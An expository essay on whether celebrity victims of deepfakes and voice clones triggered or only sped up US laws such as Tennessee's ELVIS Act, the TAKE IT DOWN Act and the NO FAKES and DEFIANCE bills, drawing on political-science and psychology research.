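# Celebrity Victims as Triggers for Laws on Deepfakes and Voice Cloning

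## Deepfakes, voice clones and the laws that govern them

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech or singing that sounds like a particular person. US senators first considered bills about deepfakes in 2018, and since 2019 every state but one has passed at least one law on them. Much of this legislation is linked to famous people. Tennessee named its law after Elvis Presley, and senators introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes in January 2024, days after fake images of Taylor Swift spread online. People disagree about whether celebrities caused these laws, sped them up or only helped win support for them.

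### What it takes to make one

Deepfakes used to require a lot of source material. In a February 2020 description included in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, the US Government Accountability Office described feeding hundreds or thousands of images into a neural network (a computer system that learns patterns from data) until it could reconstruct a face. This method suited targets with hours of footage online, mostly actors, singers and politicians.

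Newer tools are already trained on very large numbers of other people's faces and voices, so they need only a small sample of the target. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that imitated a voice from a three-second recording. Other tools can make a fake nude from one photograph. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, described a case in which a high-school student takes a classmate's picture from the internet, has an AI tool "nudify" it and sends the result around the school (*Unanimous Consent Requests*, Congressional Record, 2024).

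Making deepfake pornography also takes less skill than it used to. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2025), generative AI turned a niche, laborious practice into a widely accessible one, with websites that do the work for the customer. They add that the targets are increasingly people with no public profile, often at the perpetrator's own school or workplace. So the typical victim was probably no longer a celebrity by the time legislators took up the subject seriously, even if the best-known victim was.

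Voice clones followed a similar course. *All Shook Up*, a law review note on Tennessee's statute, describes a TikTok user who posted an AI-made song in early 2024 as a leak of "Fortnight", a then-unreleased Taylor Swift single, and many listeners believed it (Rodgers, 2025). In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote in the state's Democratic primary.

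### What the law offered before 2023

Before 2023, a victim like Swift or Cruz's schoolgirl had three main bodies of law to try. Legislators and judges had developed nearly all of this law to address other wrongs.

The right of publicity lets people control the use, mostly commercial, of their name, likeness and sometimes voice. Rodgers traces it to court decisions of the 1950s, which treated it as part of privacy; in 1977 the Supreme Court recognised it as a separate right. It is a matter of state law, so its scope varies by state. Only a handful of states covered the voice, including California, where a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler in 1988 after a Ford commercial used a sound-alike. Despite Tennessee's music industry, its 1984 statute did not cover the voice. It protected name, photograph and likeness, and only against commercial use.

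That last condition excluded many people. A federal court found no violation when a gossip website ran an article about a Tennessee news anchor, because nothing connected the use of the anchor's name and picture to any rise in visitors or advertising revenue. Plaintiffs under the Tennessee statute also had to show that their identity had commercial value, which a singer can usually do but a teacher whose voice a pupil has cloned for a joke cannot. Even a singer has difficulty if an anonymous fan gives the fake song away.

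Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation, whether or not they are made for commercial purposes, and a convincing deepfake can qualify. But a visible label saying that a video is AI-made weakens the claim that anyone took it for fact. Public figures must also prove that the publisher knew of the falsehood or recklessly ignored it, so fame makes these cases harder to win. It can also be hard to find someone to sue, because the person who posted the fake is often anonymous and Section 230, a federal provision of 1996, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Section 230 can also override newer state laws. Ballotpedia reports that in August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to stop California from enforcing a statute on deceptive election content against the platforms X and Rumble.

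Laws against non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of a person, shared without consent) came closest to covering sexual deepfakes. States started passing them in the early 2010s in response to "revenge porn", and 48 states had one by 2023, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. But legislators had written many of them for real photographs, and a fake nude is not a photograph of the victim's body. At the beginning of 2025, only 32 states had laws that addressed sexual deepfakes, by Ballotpedia's count. Congress had created a federal right to sue over intimate images in 2022, but it also applied to real ones.

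### The laws in question

Much of the newer legislation uses the term "digital replica" for a highly realistic computer-made imitation of a person's voice or likeness. Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced that May, a digital replica must be "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". An individual is any human being, living or dead, so the person need not be famous or have sold anything.

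State legislatures started earlier, with Virginia and California passing laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019. California and Texas passed the first election-deepfake laws the same year, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026) gives the state totals for 2026, and Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, from a site that tracks members of Congress, gives the federal bill's status that year.

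| Date | Law or bill | In one line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First state election laws | California and Texas act against deepfakes in election campaigns | Kansas Press Association |
| 2023 to 2026 | NO FAKES bills (federal, not passed) | Would give every person a property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness | U.S. Senate |
| 21 March 2024 | ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Adds the voice, real or simulated, to the state's right of publicity; in force since 1 July 2024 | Rodgers |
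| 19 May 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | Makes publishing non-consensual intimate imagery, real or AI-made, a crime, and requires platforms to remove it on notice | Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro |
| 13 January 2026 | DEFIANCE Act (federal, passed by the Senate only) | Would let people sue those who knowingly make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes of them | Semblen |
| 1 January to 30 July 2026 | New state laws | 58 enacted, against 64 by the same point in 2025 | Ryan |

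All four capitalised names are acronyms whose full titles were written to fit the word. NO FAKES, for instance, stands for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe, which suggests that its drafters had the entertainment industry in mind.

### How a bill passes, and how it dies

A member of Congress introduces a bill, and the House or Senate refers it to the committee that handles the subject. Most bills go no further. If the committee approves a bill, it sends the bill to the full chamber, often with changes, to wait for a vote. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president.

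Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the 2026 version of NO FAKES on 20 May with 15 co-sponsors from both parties. The Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June by a voice vote with no dissent, as the lawyer Donaldson (2026) reported. Six days later the committee sent it to the full Senate with a replacement text, and it was given calendar number 446. A place on the calendar does not guarantee a vote. The majority leader chooses what comes to the floor, a contested bill can take up days there, and ending debate on it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators.

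The Senate can pass a bill very quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Leaders normally check with their colleagues beforehand. The DEFIANCE Act had been in committee since May 2025. According to the legislative record at Bill Sponsor, the Senate took it out of committee, passed it and sent it to the House all on 13 January 2026.

One senator's objection can stop a bill from passing by unanimous consent, and objections have held up all three federal measures at some point. In June 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, spoke against an earlier DEFIANCE bill on the ground that it would expose well-meaning platforms to a flood of lawsuits. That September, Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to Ted Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers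 from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*. On 30 September 2026 Cruz himself blocked a deepfake bill championed by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a lead sponsor of NO FAKES. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), this renewed a long-running quarrel between them over how to regulate AI.

Unanimous consent leaves very little evidence of why senators went along, which makes it harder to argue about causes. Semblen classifies members of Congress by their own public words, and in early December 2026 it could identify only eight of 533 as supporters of the DEFIANCE Act. The other 525 were not on record, including most of the senators who had let the bill through by not objecting.

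A bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of a two-year Congress expires. Sponsors can reintroduce it, but it starts from the beginning. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. As of 2 December 2026, the Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act but the House had not voted on it, and neither chamber had passed the NO FAKES Act. If the DEFIANCE Act expires, it will be for the second time, because the House let an earlier version lapse after the Senate passed it in July 2024.

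States can move much faster than Congress. Tennessee's ELVIS Act went from introduction to signature in under three months, without a single vote against it. This makes it easier to match a state law to a particular event, since only a few weeks may separate them, while a federal law may come two or three years later, after many other scandals.

### Kinds of victim and the parts they play

Victims fall into four groups according to how well the public knows them. Famous victims are celebrities, including politicians. Ordinary named victims are private people whom the public knows by name, such as Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl who spoke up after a classmate circulated fake nudes of her. Anonymous victims appear only in statistics, or are not known at all. Future victims have not been harmed yet, or have not been born.

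A single deepfake can have both famous and anonymous victims. The New Hampshire robocalls imitated Joe Biden, but the people they were meant to trick out of voting were anonymous. An anonymous victim can also become well known, as Berry did by going public.

A victim's role in making a law is separate from their fame. A trigger is an event without which a law would not have passed when it did, or not in that form. An accelerator speeds up a law already drafted or under way. A spokesperson is someone, harmed or not, whose fame or story helps to win support. Paris Hilton acted as a spokesperson on 17 November 2026, when she returned to the Capitol to press for a House vote on the DEFIANCE Act. The bill had stalled in the House after the Senate passed it in January, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026).

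The distinction between a trigger and an accelerator is not sharp, because a bill that passes early has still passed at a time when it otherwise would not have. In practice, an event was an accelerator if it only sped up an existing draft, and a trigger if nobody was working on a bill or if the event changed what the bill contained. The same person may be a trigger for one law and a spokesperson for the next.

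### Tests of cause

Nobody can rerun 2024 without Taylor Swift in it. What there is instead is circumstantial evidence, and five questions are useful for sorting it.

The most decisive of the five questions is whether somebody had drafted the bill before the event, because an event cannot have prompted a text that already existed. This is fairly easy to check, since bills carry dates, but an introduction date gives only the latest possible time of drafting, so drafts that circulated earlier are better evidence. Wikipedia's article on the *No Fakes Act* dates a discussion draft to 2023, a year before the bill was formally introduced, so nothing that happened to a celebrity in 2024 can have prompted that draft.

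Ryan reports that 87% of state deepfake laws date from 2024 or later, but this doesn't show that celebrity cases prompted them. Cheap image and voice tools spread over the same years, and would have produced more victims and more bills with no celebrity involved. Comparing bills by subject would be a sharper test. If the Swift images drove legislation, bills on sexual deepfakes should have risen faster than bills on election deepfakes, which the images did not involve.

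Whether a law's sponsors named the victim is the easiest evidence to find and probably the weakest. Politicians pick stories for their effect on an audience, so a name in a speech shows little more than that the person was useful as a spokesperson. The absence of a name may be more informative, because the claim that a case triggered a law is doubtful if the sponsors never mentioned the case in speeches or press releases.

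A law's text can also be compared with the injury said to have prompted it. A law that grew out of a cloned singing voice should cover cloned voices, and the ELVIS Act does. Provisions that are of no use to the supposed victim suggest that other people influenced the drafting. In the May 2026 text of the NO FAKES bill, the right over one's replica lasts for ten years after death, and for up to seventy if the heirs keep using it publicly. This extension helps estates considerably, but does not help a living singer with a fake song on TikTok.

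The last question is whether places without such an event also passed laws at about the same time. If they did, the event looks less necessary. A fake of Taylor Swift reaches every state at once, so no state is a proper control group. Local cases, such as a scandal at one school, give a better comparison, and so do other countries, though Swift is famous in most of those too.

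## How harm to one person can move a legislature

A new statute prompted by an injury to a celebrity usually follows six steps: the injury occurs, the press covers it, officials accept it as a problem for government, somebody has a bill ready, a legislator sponsors the bill, and a chamber votes on it. The process can stop at any step.

### Problems, policies and politics

Many political scientists start from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In the late 1970s, Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport, to learn why officials take up some subjects and ignore others that look just as serious.

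Kingdon argued that problems, policies and politics develop more or less separately. Officials learn of problems from statistics, disasters and complaints. Specialists draft and revise policy proposals for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. He used the term "policy window" for the moment when all three line up. It doesn't stay open for long, and somebody has to use it to connect a problem to a proposal that politicians will accept.

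Advocates often have the solution before the problem arrives. One of Kingdon's interviewees compared them to surfers, who must already be out on the water when the big wave comes. Kingdon also found that presidents, members of Congress and the press mostly set the agenda, while staff, civil servants, academics and lobbyists mostly write the options. A famous victim could therefore put deepfakes on the agenda without influencing the text of the bill.

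### From the event to the vote

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. The timing matters because a company or agency that would rather keep a problem quiet usually hears of it first and can prepare its answer, but it has no such head start after a focusing event.

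The fake images of Taylor Swift meet these conditions quite well. A fake nude at a school usually does not, because the head teacher hears of it first, then some parents, and the wider public may never hear of it. A gradual rise in fraud with cloned voices doesn't meet them either, because it isn't an event, however much money people lose.

Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that they affect policy more when an organised group is ready to use them. Scientists and engineers were already pressing for earthquake research and safer buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief after them.

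Press attention then has to last long enough for legislators to act. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described its usual course, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and victims care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that government can fix the problem quickly. People later realise what a fix would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest fades, often because another issue has come along, and the problem gets only occasional attention for a long time, but any law that passed in the meantime stays in force.

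A state legislature in session can pass a bill before the public loses interest, but Congress rarely can.

Downs thought the issue-attention cycle would affect problems that hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit most people, and soon stop being exciting. Image generators meet the first two conditions, since far more people enjoy them than suffer from them. Whether they meet the third may depend on who the victims are. A fake of another star makes news and can restart the cycle, which yet another high school case probably can't do.

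Officials must also decide that the matter is theirs to solve. Kingdon distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think somebody should do something about. In December 2018 the film star Scarlett Johansson, a frequent target of deepfake pornography, told the *Washington Post* that trying to protect oneself online was basically a lost cause. Congress did not pass a law against sexual deepfakes until more than six years later. While the victims were mostly actresses, legislators may have found the harm easier to dismiss as a hazard of stardom.

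Having a bill ready saves months. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The spill was a very powerful accelerator in the sense used here. Without a draft, the chance to pass a law may be gone before legislators agree on definitions, or they may rush through one that courts later strike down.

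The sponsor has to be well placed and persistent. The successful policy entrepreneurs Kingdon described had a claim to be heard, good connections or bargaining skill, and above all persistence. A sponsor can sit on the wrong committee, lose an election or, like Cruz and Blackburn, fall out with a colleague whose consent the bill needs.

A victim's name on a bill can make it awkward to vote against. Socia's *Driving Public Support* (2022) describes how naming a bill after a victim puts its supporters on the victim's side and makes opponents look indifferent to the crime. Socia cites Fanarraga's finding that more than half of the federal laws named after victims had first failed as unnamed bills. The name may not be the only reason they later passed, since a bill on its second attempt has also had more time to gather supporters. Named bills don't always pass, either. Oklahoma legislators have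 proposed the Bobbi White Act, named after a teacher killed by a distracted driver, in several sessions since 2017, but as of 2021 it had not passed the state senate.

### One victim against many

The usual psychological explanation for why harm to one person can move a legislature is the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more help to one named victim than to many described by statistics. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in 1968. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation, strangers will flood the post office with small change. But if people hear that without a new sales tax hospitals will get slightly worse and a few more patients will die, hardly anyone will give money.

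In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) examined four possible causes of the effect and found support for one, the proportion of people at risk whom help would save. A girl stuck in a well is the only person at risk, so rescuing her saves 100% of the group.

Ten years later, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported the experiment that made the effect famous. The researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the statistics gave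 $1.17.

Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. In that group, donations for Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations after the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, Rokia alone raised $2.38, the statistics alone $1.14, and a letter containing both only $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically reduces sympathy for an individual without increasing it for the larger group of victims. If that is right, a witness who tells her story to a committee and then recites national figures may be weakening her case.

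The design had flaws, however. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that Rokia's letter had a picture, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her. The statistical letter had bullet points instead, and described adults as well as children. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The researchers ran two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 Americans, that compared appeals about one person with appeals about many and controlled for some of these differences. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of appeal.

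Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that the type of victim accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was more reliable in some cases, such as when the victim was a photographed child in poverty who bore little blame. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (2021), Sabato and Kogut found the effect in people they had put in a bad mood but not in those they had put in a good one.

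Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated the Rokia study and found no support for the effect. They estimated that the type of victim explained 0.000 of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.003. The FORRT replication database lists theirs as the only attempt to replicate that study and classifies it as a failure. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had pooled and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. After correcting for this, they estimated the correlation at 0.002.

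Identifying a victim may still affect how people feel. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a 2024 series of experiments, identified victims stirred stronger emotions in several tests but did not make people more willing to donate. The general effect of identifying a victim on whether people help now looks close to zero, so the claim that celebrities move legislatures needs a better explanation.

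### From donors to legislators

Giving a stranger two dollars is very different from voting on a statute, and results on policy don't always match results on donations. Hart and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, whose participants supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics on poverty than after a story about one poor person. In an earlier study by Hart, people supported climate policy more after reading about many polar bears in danger than about one. A possible reason is that a story about one person leads audiences to ask what that person did wrong. People used to blame victims of revenge porn for taking the picture, but victims of deepfakes took no such picture.

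Experiments on crime bills have found that a victim's story can increase support. *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (University of Texas at El Paso, 2026) describes three experiments by the psychologist Krystia Reed and colleagues, in which participants read a bill with or without a victim's story and then voted on it. *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026) reports that all the students who read about a teenager's suicide after six weeks in solitary confinement backed a bill to restrict the practice, compared with about three quarters of those who saw only the legal text. Some of the opponents had misread the bill as promoting solitary confinement. In the second experiment, with 194 adults and a bill on alcohol monitoring for parolees, nearly 80% approved with the story and about 60% without it.

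The third experiment, with 365 students, separated the name from the story. The story raised approval substantially, but a name on its own made no statistically significant difference. Socia asked 1,000 American adults about a distracted-driving bill and found more support when it carried a victim's name, though only for some of the victims tested. But the named versions also told people how the victim had died, while the unnamed one mentioned only recent accidents, so most of the increase may have come from the story rather than the name.

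Sheppard (2022) found that right-leaning participants rated a conservative law lower when it was named after a victim and higher when its title was an acronym. Left-leaning participants didn't react to either. The ELVIS Act's title is both an acronym and a famous name, but the name isn't tied to a story of an injury. Based on Reed's evidence, I expect the name alone did little for public approval.

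All of these participants were members of the public. Elected officials are harder to study, and the two best experiments on them had conflicting results. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, 2021) invited all 7,387 state legislators with a working email address to take a survey and got 623 usable replies. Some legislators read about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable childcare. Others read a plain argument for the same policies, and a control group read nothing.

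The story did not raise legislators' support for the policies, and it lowered their stated intention to act on them by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with reading nothing. The same story had worked on the general public that autumn. The drop only just reached statistical significance, and legislators who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Still, Winett and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the drop, that legislators read other people's stories sceptically because they use stories strategically themselves.

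In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and a control version only described the organisation. Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. According to The Living Library, one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error.

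Engagement here meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which are much smaller steps than a vote. But offices in states with less experience of AI responded more, which may explain why the results differed from those on childcare, where most legislators had already taken a position. Few legislators probably had a settled view on voice clones in 2023 and 2024, so a story could at least get their attention, even if it couldn't have changed their minds about an older dispute.

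Holding office does not seem to make people immune to ordinary errors of judgement either. PoliSciData's *Politicians Not Immune* summarises experiments in which serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as citizens to several such errors. Those experiments covered errors such as sticking with a failing decision, not sympathy for single victims.

Legislators may also respond to a victim indirectly, because their voters or party responded first. *Bottom Up?*, a study of more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, tracked which issues state legislators took up and who had raised them earlier. Legislators followed the lead of both politically engaged people in their own states and national politicians (New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?*, 2025). Regional media had a more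 moderate influence, according to PoliSciData. Famous victims have an advantage here because they have fans in many districts and members of Congress also discuss their cases.

### What fame adds

None of the experiments above used a celebrity victim, so we can't tell from them what fame itself contributes. The most obvious possibility is press coverage. In *Star Power* (2008), Trevor Thrall and colleagues found that celebrities often take up causes, but that most of this work gets little lasting attention from the mainstream press. They argued that it is more useful for reaching particular audiences through entertainment media and campaigners' own channels.

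These celebrities were speaking for a cause, though, and a celebrity victim is news in her own right. This suggests that Taylor Swift may have mattered much more as a target than any star who later came to Washington to speak about deepfakes.

Fame also gives people access to legislators. In *Navigating Policy by the Stars* (2009), a study of entertainers' influence on federal lawmaking, Linda Demaine argued that entertainers get this access because they are famous, whatever they know about the subject. In the best-known example, Jane Fonda, Sissy Spacek and Jessica Lange, who had all played farm women in films, spoke to a group of House Democrats about the farm crisis in 1985. A singer whose voice has been cloned is a much better witness because she knows the subject at first hand. A schoolgirl whose voice has been cloned knows it too, but committee staff have to find her first, and her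 parents have to agree.

Celebrities can also afford lawsuits that most private victims cannot. Bette Midler's suit over the Ford commercial, for instance, set a precedent that other performers could use.

Finally, famous victims have an organised trade behind them. Actors and singers have unions, record companies, agents and industry associations, with permanent staff in Washington and the state capitals who keep working after the press has lost interest. A private victim of a deepfake may have a sympathetic local legislator and perhaps a charity. In Downs's terms, an organised trade can keep a bill alive through the years when hardly anyone is paying attention, and that may matter more than the original headlines.

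### Who gains and who pays

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups have lobbyists and others don't. Suppose a law would be worth V to a group, one member would receive a share F of that value, and the campaign would cost C. The member will pay for the campaign alone if F × V is greater than C. Otherwise each member does better by waiting for someone else to pay, since everybody benefits from the law no matter who paid for it.

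Group size affects whether anyone will pay to campaign for a law, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a law on voice clones is worth $100 million to the music business, and a campaign costs $2 million. A record company with 30% of the market would gain $30 million, so it would pay for the campaign even if nobody else contributed. Now suppose a law on fake nudes is also worth $100 million, but spread across a million people at risk, or $100 each. None of them would spend $2 million to gain $100, and few would spend even an afternoon campaigning.

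Olson argued that large groups can overcome the free-rider problem by offering benefits only to members. Actors join a union for its contracts and health plan, and their dues also pay for its lobbyists. People at risk of appearing in a deepfake have no such organisation to join.

Olson's theory gives too little weight to anger and grief. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her thirteen-year-old daughter. An ordinary named victim helped the organization become one of the most effective lobbies in the country, on behalf of a very large and scattered group. Such cases are exceptions, but they are the relevant ones for judging whether a single injury changed the law.

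James Q. Wilson extended this account in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He argued that the politics of a measure depend on whether its benefits and its costs each fall on a few people or on many, which gives four kinds of politics. The deepfake examples in the table apply his scheme.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: performers and record companies against AI firms and platforms | Client politics: performers gain a right over their voices, and the public loses a little freedom to imitate them |
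| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: platforms must remove fake nudes of anybody who complains | Majoritarian politics: a general ban on fraud with cloned voices |

Laws against AI imitation of performers clearly belong in the top row, because they benefit singers, actors, their companies and their heirs. Who loses depends on the place and on how the law is drafted. In a state with a large music business and few AI companies, the losers are mainly parodists, hobbyists and listeners, each of whom loses very little. Wilson would expect such a law to pass quickly and quietly there, and Tennessee's unanimous vote fits that expectation.

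In Congress, companies that run platforms and sell voice software also have lobbyists, so the same proposal becomes a fight between organised groups. Drafters can ease that fight by reducing the companies' costs, for example by exempting a platform from liability if it removes a fake promptly after a complaint. The measure then moves towards client politics, and the remaining burden falls on people who aren't represented in the negotiations.

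Sexual deepfakes belong in the lower left, because almost anyone could be a victim while the duty to act falls on a small number of platforms. Wilson thought such measures would normally fail, since those who must act have strong reason to oppose them and those who benefit barely notice. They succeed when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and embarrass the opponents. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is the standard example.

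A scandal should therefore matter most when the people a law would protect are numerous and unorganised, and least when they already lobby together. If so, a celebrity case is more likely to have triggered a law on fake nudes, which mainly protects people who aren't celebrities, than a law on cloned voices, which protects celebrities.

### The rival explanation

Sceptics argue that organised interests wanted laws on voice and likeness anyway and had their lawyers write them, and that the famous victim is only a spokesperson. In their view, the harm to the victim affects when the law is announced and little else.

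Much of the theory supports the view that a victim's case can help pass a bill that others had already prepared. Kingdon's policy specialists have drafts ready before an opportunity to pass them arises, and Olson's small groups have the resources to keep drafts ready. Even a sponsor who sincerely believes that the victim was the reason for the bill may be working from a text that somebody else supplied.

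But organised interests often lose. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 lobbying issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often did not win and that usually nothing changed for years. An industry that has drafted a bill may still need something else, such as a well-known victim, to get it past the committee stage. The sceptics would then be right that the industry wrote the bill, but that would not explain why it passed.

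A bill's pace, like the dates of its drafts, can help show whether the harm to the victim moved the legislature or the victim was only a spokesperson for a lobby. If the victim was only a spokesperson, the bill should move about as fast as others the lobby supports. If the harm mattered, the bill should visibly speed up afterward, for example by quickly gaining new sponsors or getting a sudden hearing after being stuck.

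## Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee legislators changed the law on Elvis Presley's behalf forty years before they named an act after him. When Presley died in Memphis in 1977, his name and face were very valuable to souvenir sellers. A Memphis foundation offered pewter statuettes of him without permission from the company that held the exclusive licence, and the courts had to decide whether his right of publicity survived his death.

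Fowler and Fowler recount in *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* that a federal trial court held that the right had passed to Presley's estate. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, reversed that decision in 1980. Its judges asked how long an inherited right would last and whether the state could tax it. They pointed out that nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, although a good reputation also takes effort to build. They also thought that the prospect of leaving fame to one's heirs would not produce more or better entertainment, because fame is so often a matter of luck.

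The state legislature responded with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which gave every individual an inheritable property right in their name, photograph and likeness. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that legislators passed it largely to extend Presley's rights past his death (Rothman, 2024, *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*).

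Three years later, in *State ex rel. Elvis Presley International Memorial Foundation v. Crowell* (1987), the Tennessee Court of Appeals reached the same result under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. The case concerned corporations' use of Presley's name after his death. The court reasoned that the right of publicity is property, because people can own, use and sell it during their lives, and that it therefore passes to heirs. It added that celebrities expect to build up something valuable for their families, that licences would immediately lose their value if the right ended at death, and that an inheritable right helps protect the public from false endorsements.

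There is therefore a good case that the 1984 act had a celebrity trigger, although the event was a lost lawsuit and the main beneficiary was an estate. Strangely, the act did not cover the voice, even though legislators had a singer in mind.

### From a fake song to a bill

In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter known as Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that used cloned voices of the stars Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of streams before Universal Music Group had it removed from streaming services and TikTok, according to Dazed. The song's success alarmed record companies partly because copyright protects particular recordings and compositions, and a new song in a cloned voice may copy neither.

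The music business had organised before the song came out. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 40 groups, including unions and trade associations, launched on 16 March 2023 at the South by Southwest festival. Its members included the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and the players' associations of three sports leagues. One of its seven founding principles was that using a performer's voice or likeness requires consent and fair payment (RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023)).

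So "Heart on My Sleeve" did not create the coalition or its demand for consent. But in its founding principles, the coalition mostly asked AI companies to follow existing law and governments not to weaken it, and did not propose a new statute on voices.

The idea for the statute seems to have come later, from Gebre Waddell, who runs a Memphis company that catalogues music credits and was an officer of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. Waddell told the Memphis Flyer that it started at a party for hip-hop's fiftieth anniversary, "not long after" the fake Drake song, when guests kept bringing up AI. He suggested adding AI to a state's existing right of publicity law, which might build momentum for a federal one. He wrote a draft and showed it to people on a video call. Soon afterwards the RIAA wrote its own version, and a press conference quickly followed.

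This is one participant's recollection, and he is plainly proud of his part. But he had no obvious reason to say the idea came after the song if he had thought of it earlier.

### Ten weeks in Nashville

Governor Bill Lee announced the bill on 10 January 2024 at Studio A, a historic recording studio in Nashville. Senator Jack Johnson and Representative William Lamberth, the Republican majority leaders of the two chambers, sponsored it. The governor's press release described the bill as protection for songwriters, performers and music industry professionals, and credited the industry with 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of the state's economy (Tennessee Governor's Office's *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024)).

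The music industry had as large a role in the event as the governor. Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA, emceed and spent nearly five minutes naming the institutions, companies and musicians present, according to WPLN's *Tennessee proposal aims to protect musicians from AI voice impersonation*. Lee said the bill's name recalled the 1984 law, which the state had adopted partly because of "the robbing of the Elvis identity". Neither WPLN nor Cantrell (2024), in *Governor Bill Lee Introduces ELVIS Act For Likeness, Voice & Image Protection*, reported any mention of Drake or The Weeknd in the day's remarks.

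The House received the bill on 24 January, and a subcommittee took it up on 13 February. The actor and singer Chrissy Metz, the songwriter Jamie Moore and the RIAA's Jessie Richard spoke for it. The Motion Picture Association and TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, opposed it as drafted. The film studios worried about their freedom to portray real people, and TechNet thought the wording too broad. The subcommittee approved the bill unanimously.

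Two full committees considered the bill on 27 February, and both approved it unanimously. David Hodges, a songwriter and co-founder of the band Evanescence, testified in both chambers, alongside the singer Natalie Grant in the House and the singer Matt Maher in the Senate. Nearly 60 music advocates spent the day meeting legislators, according to the Recording Academy.

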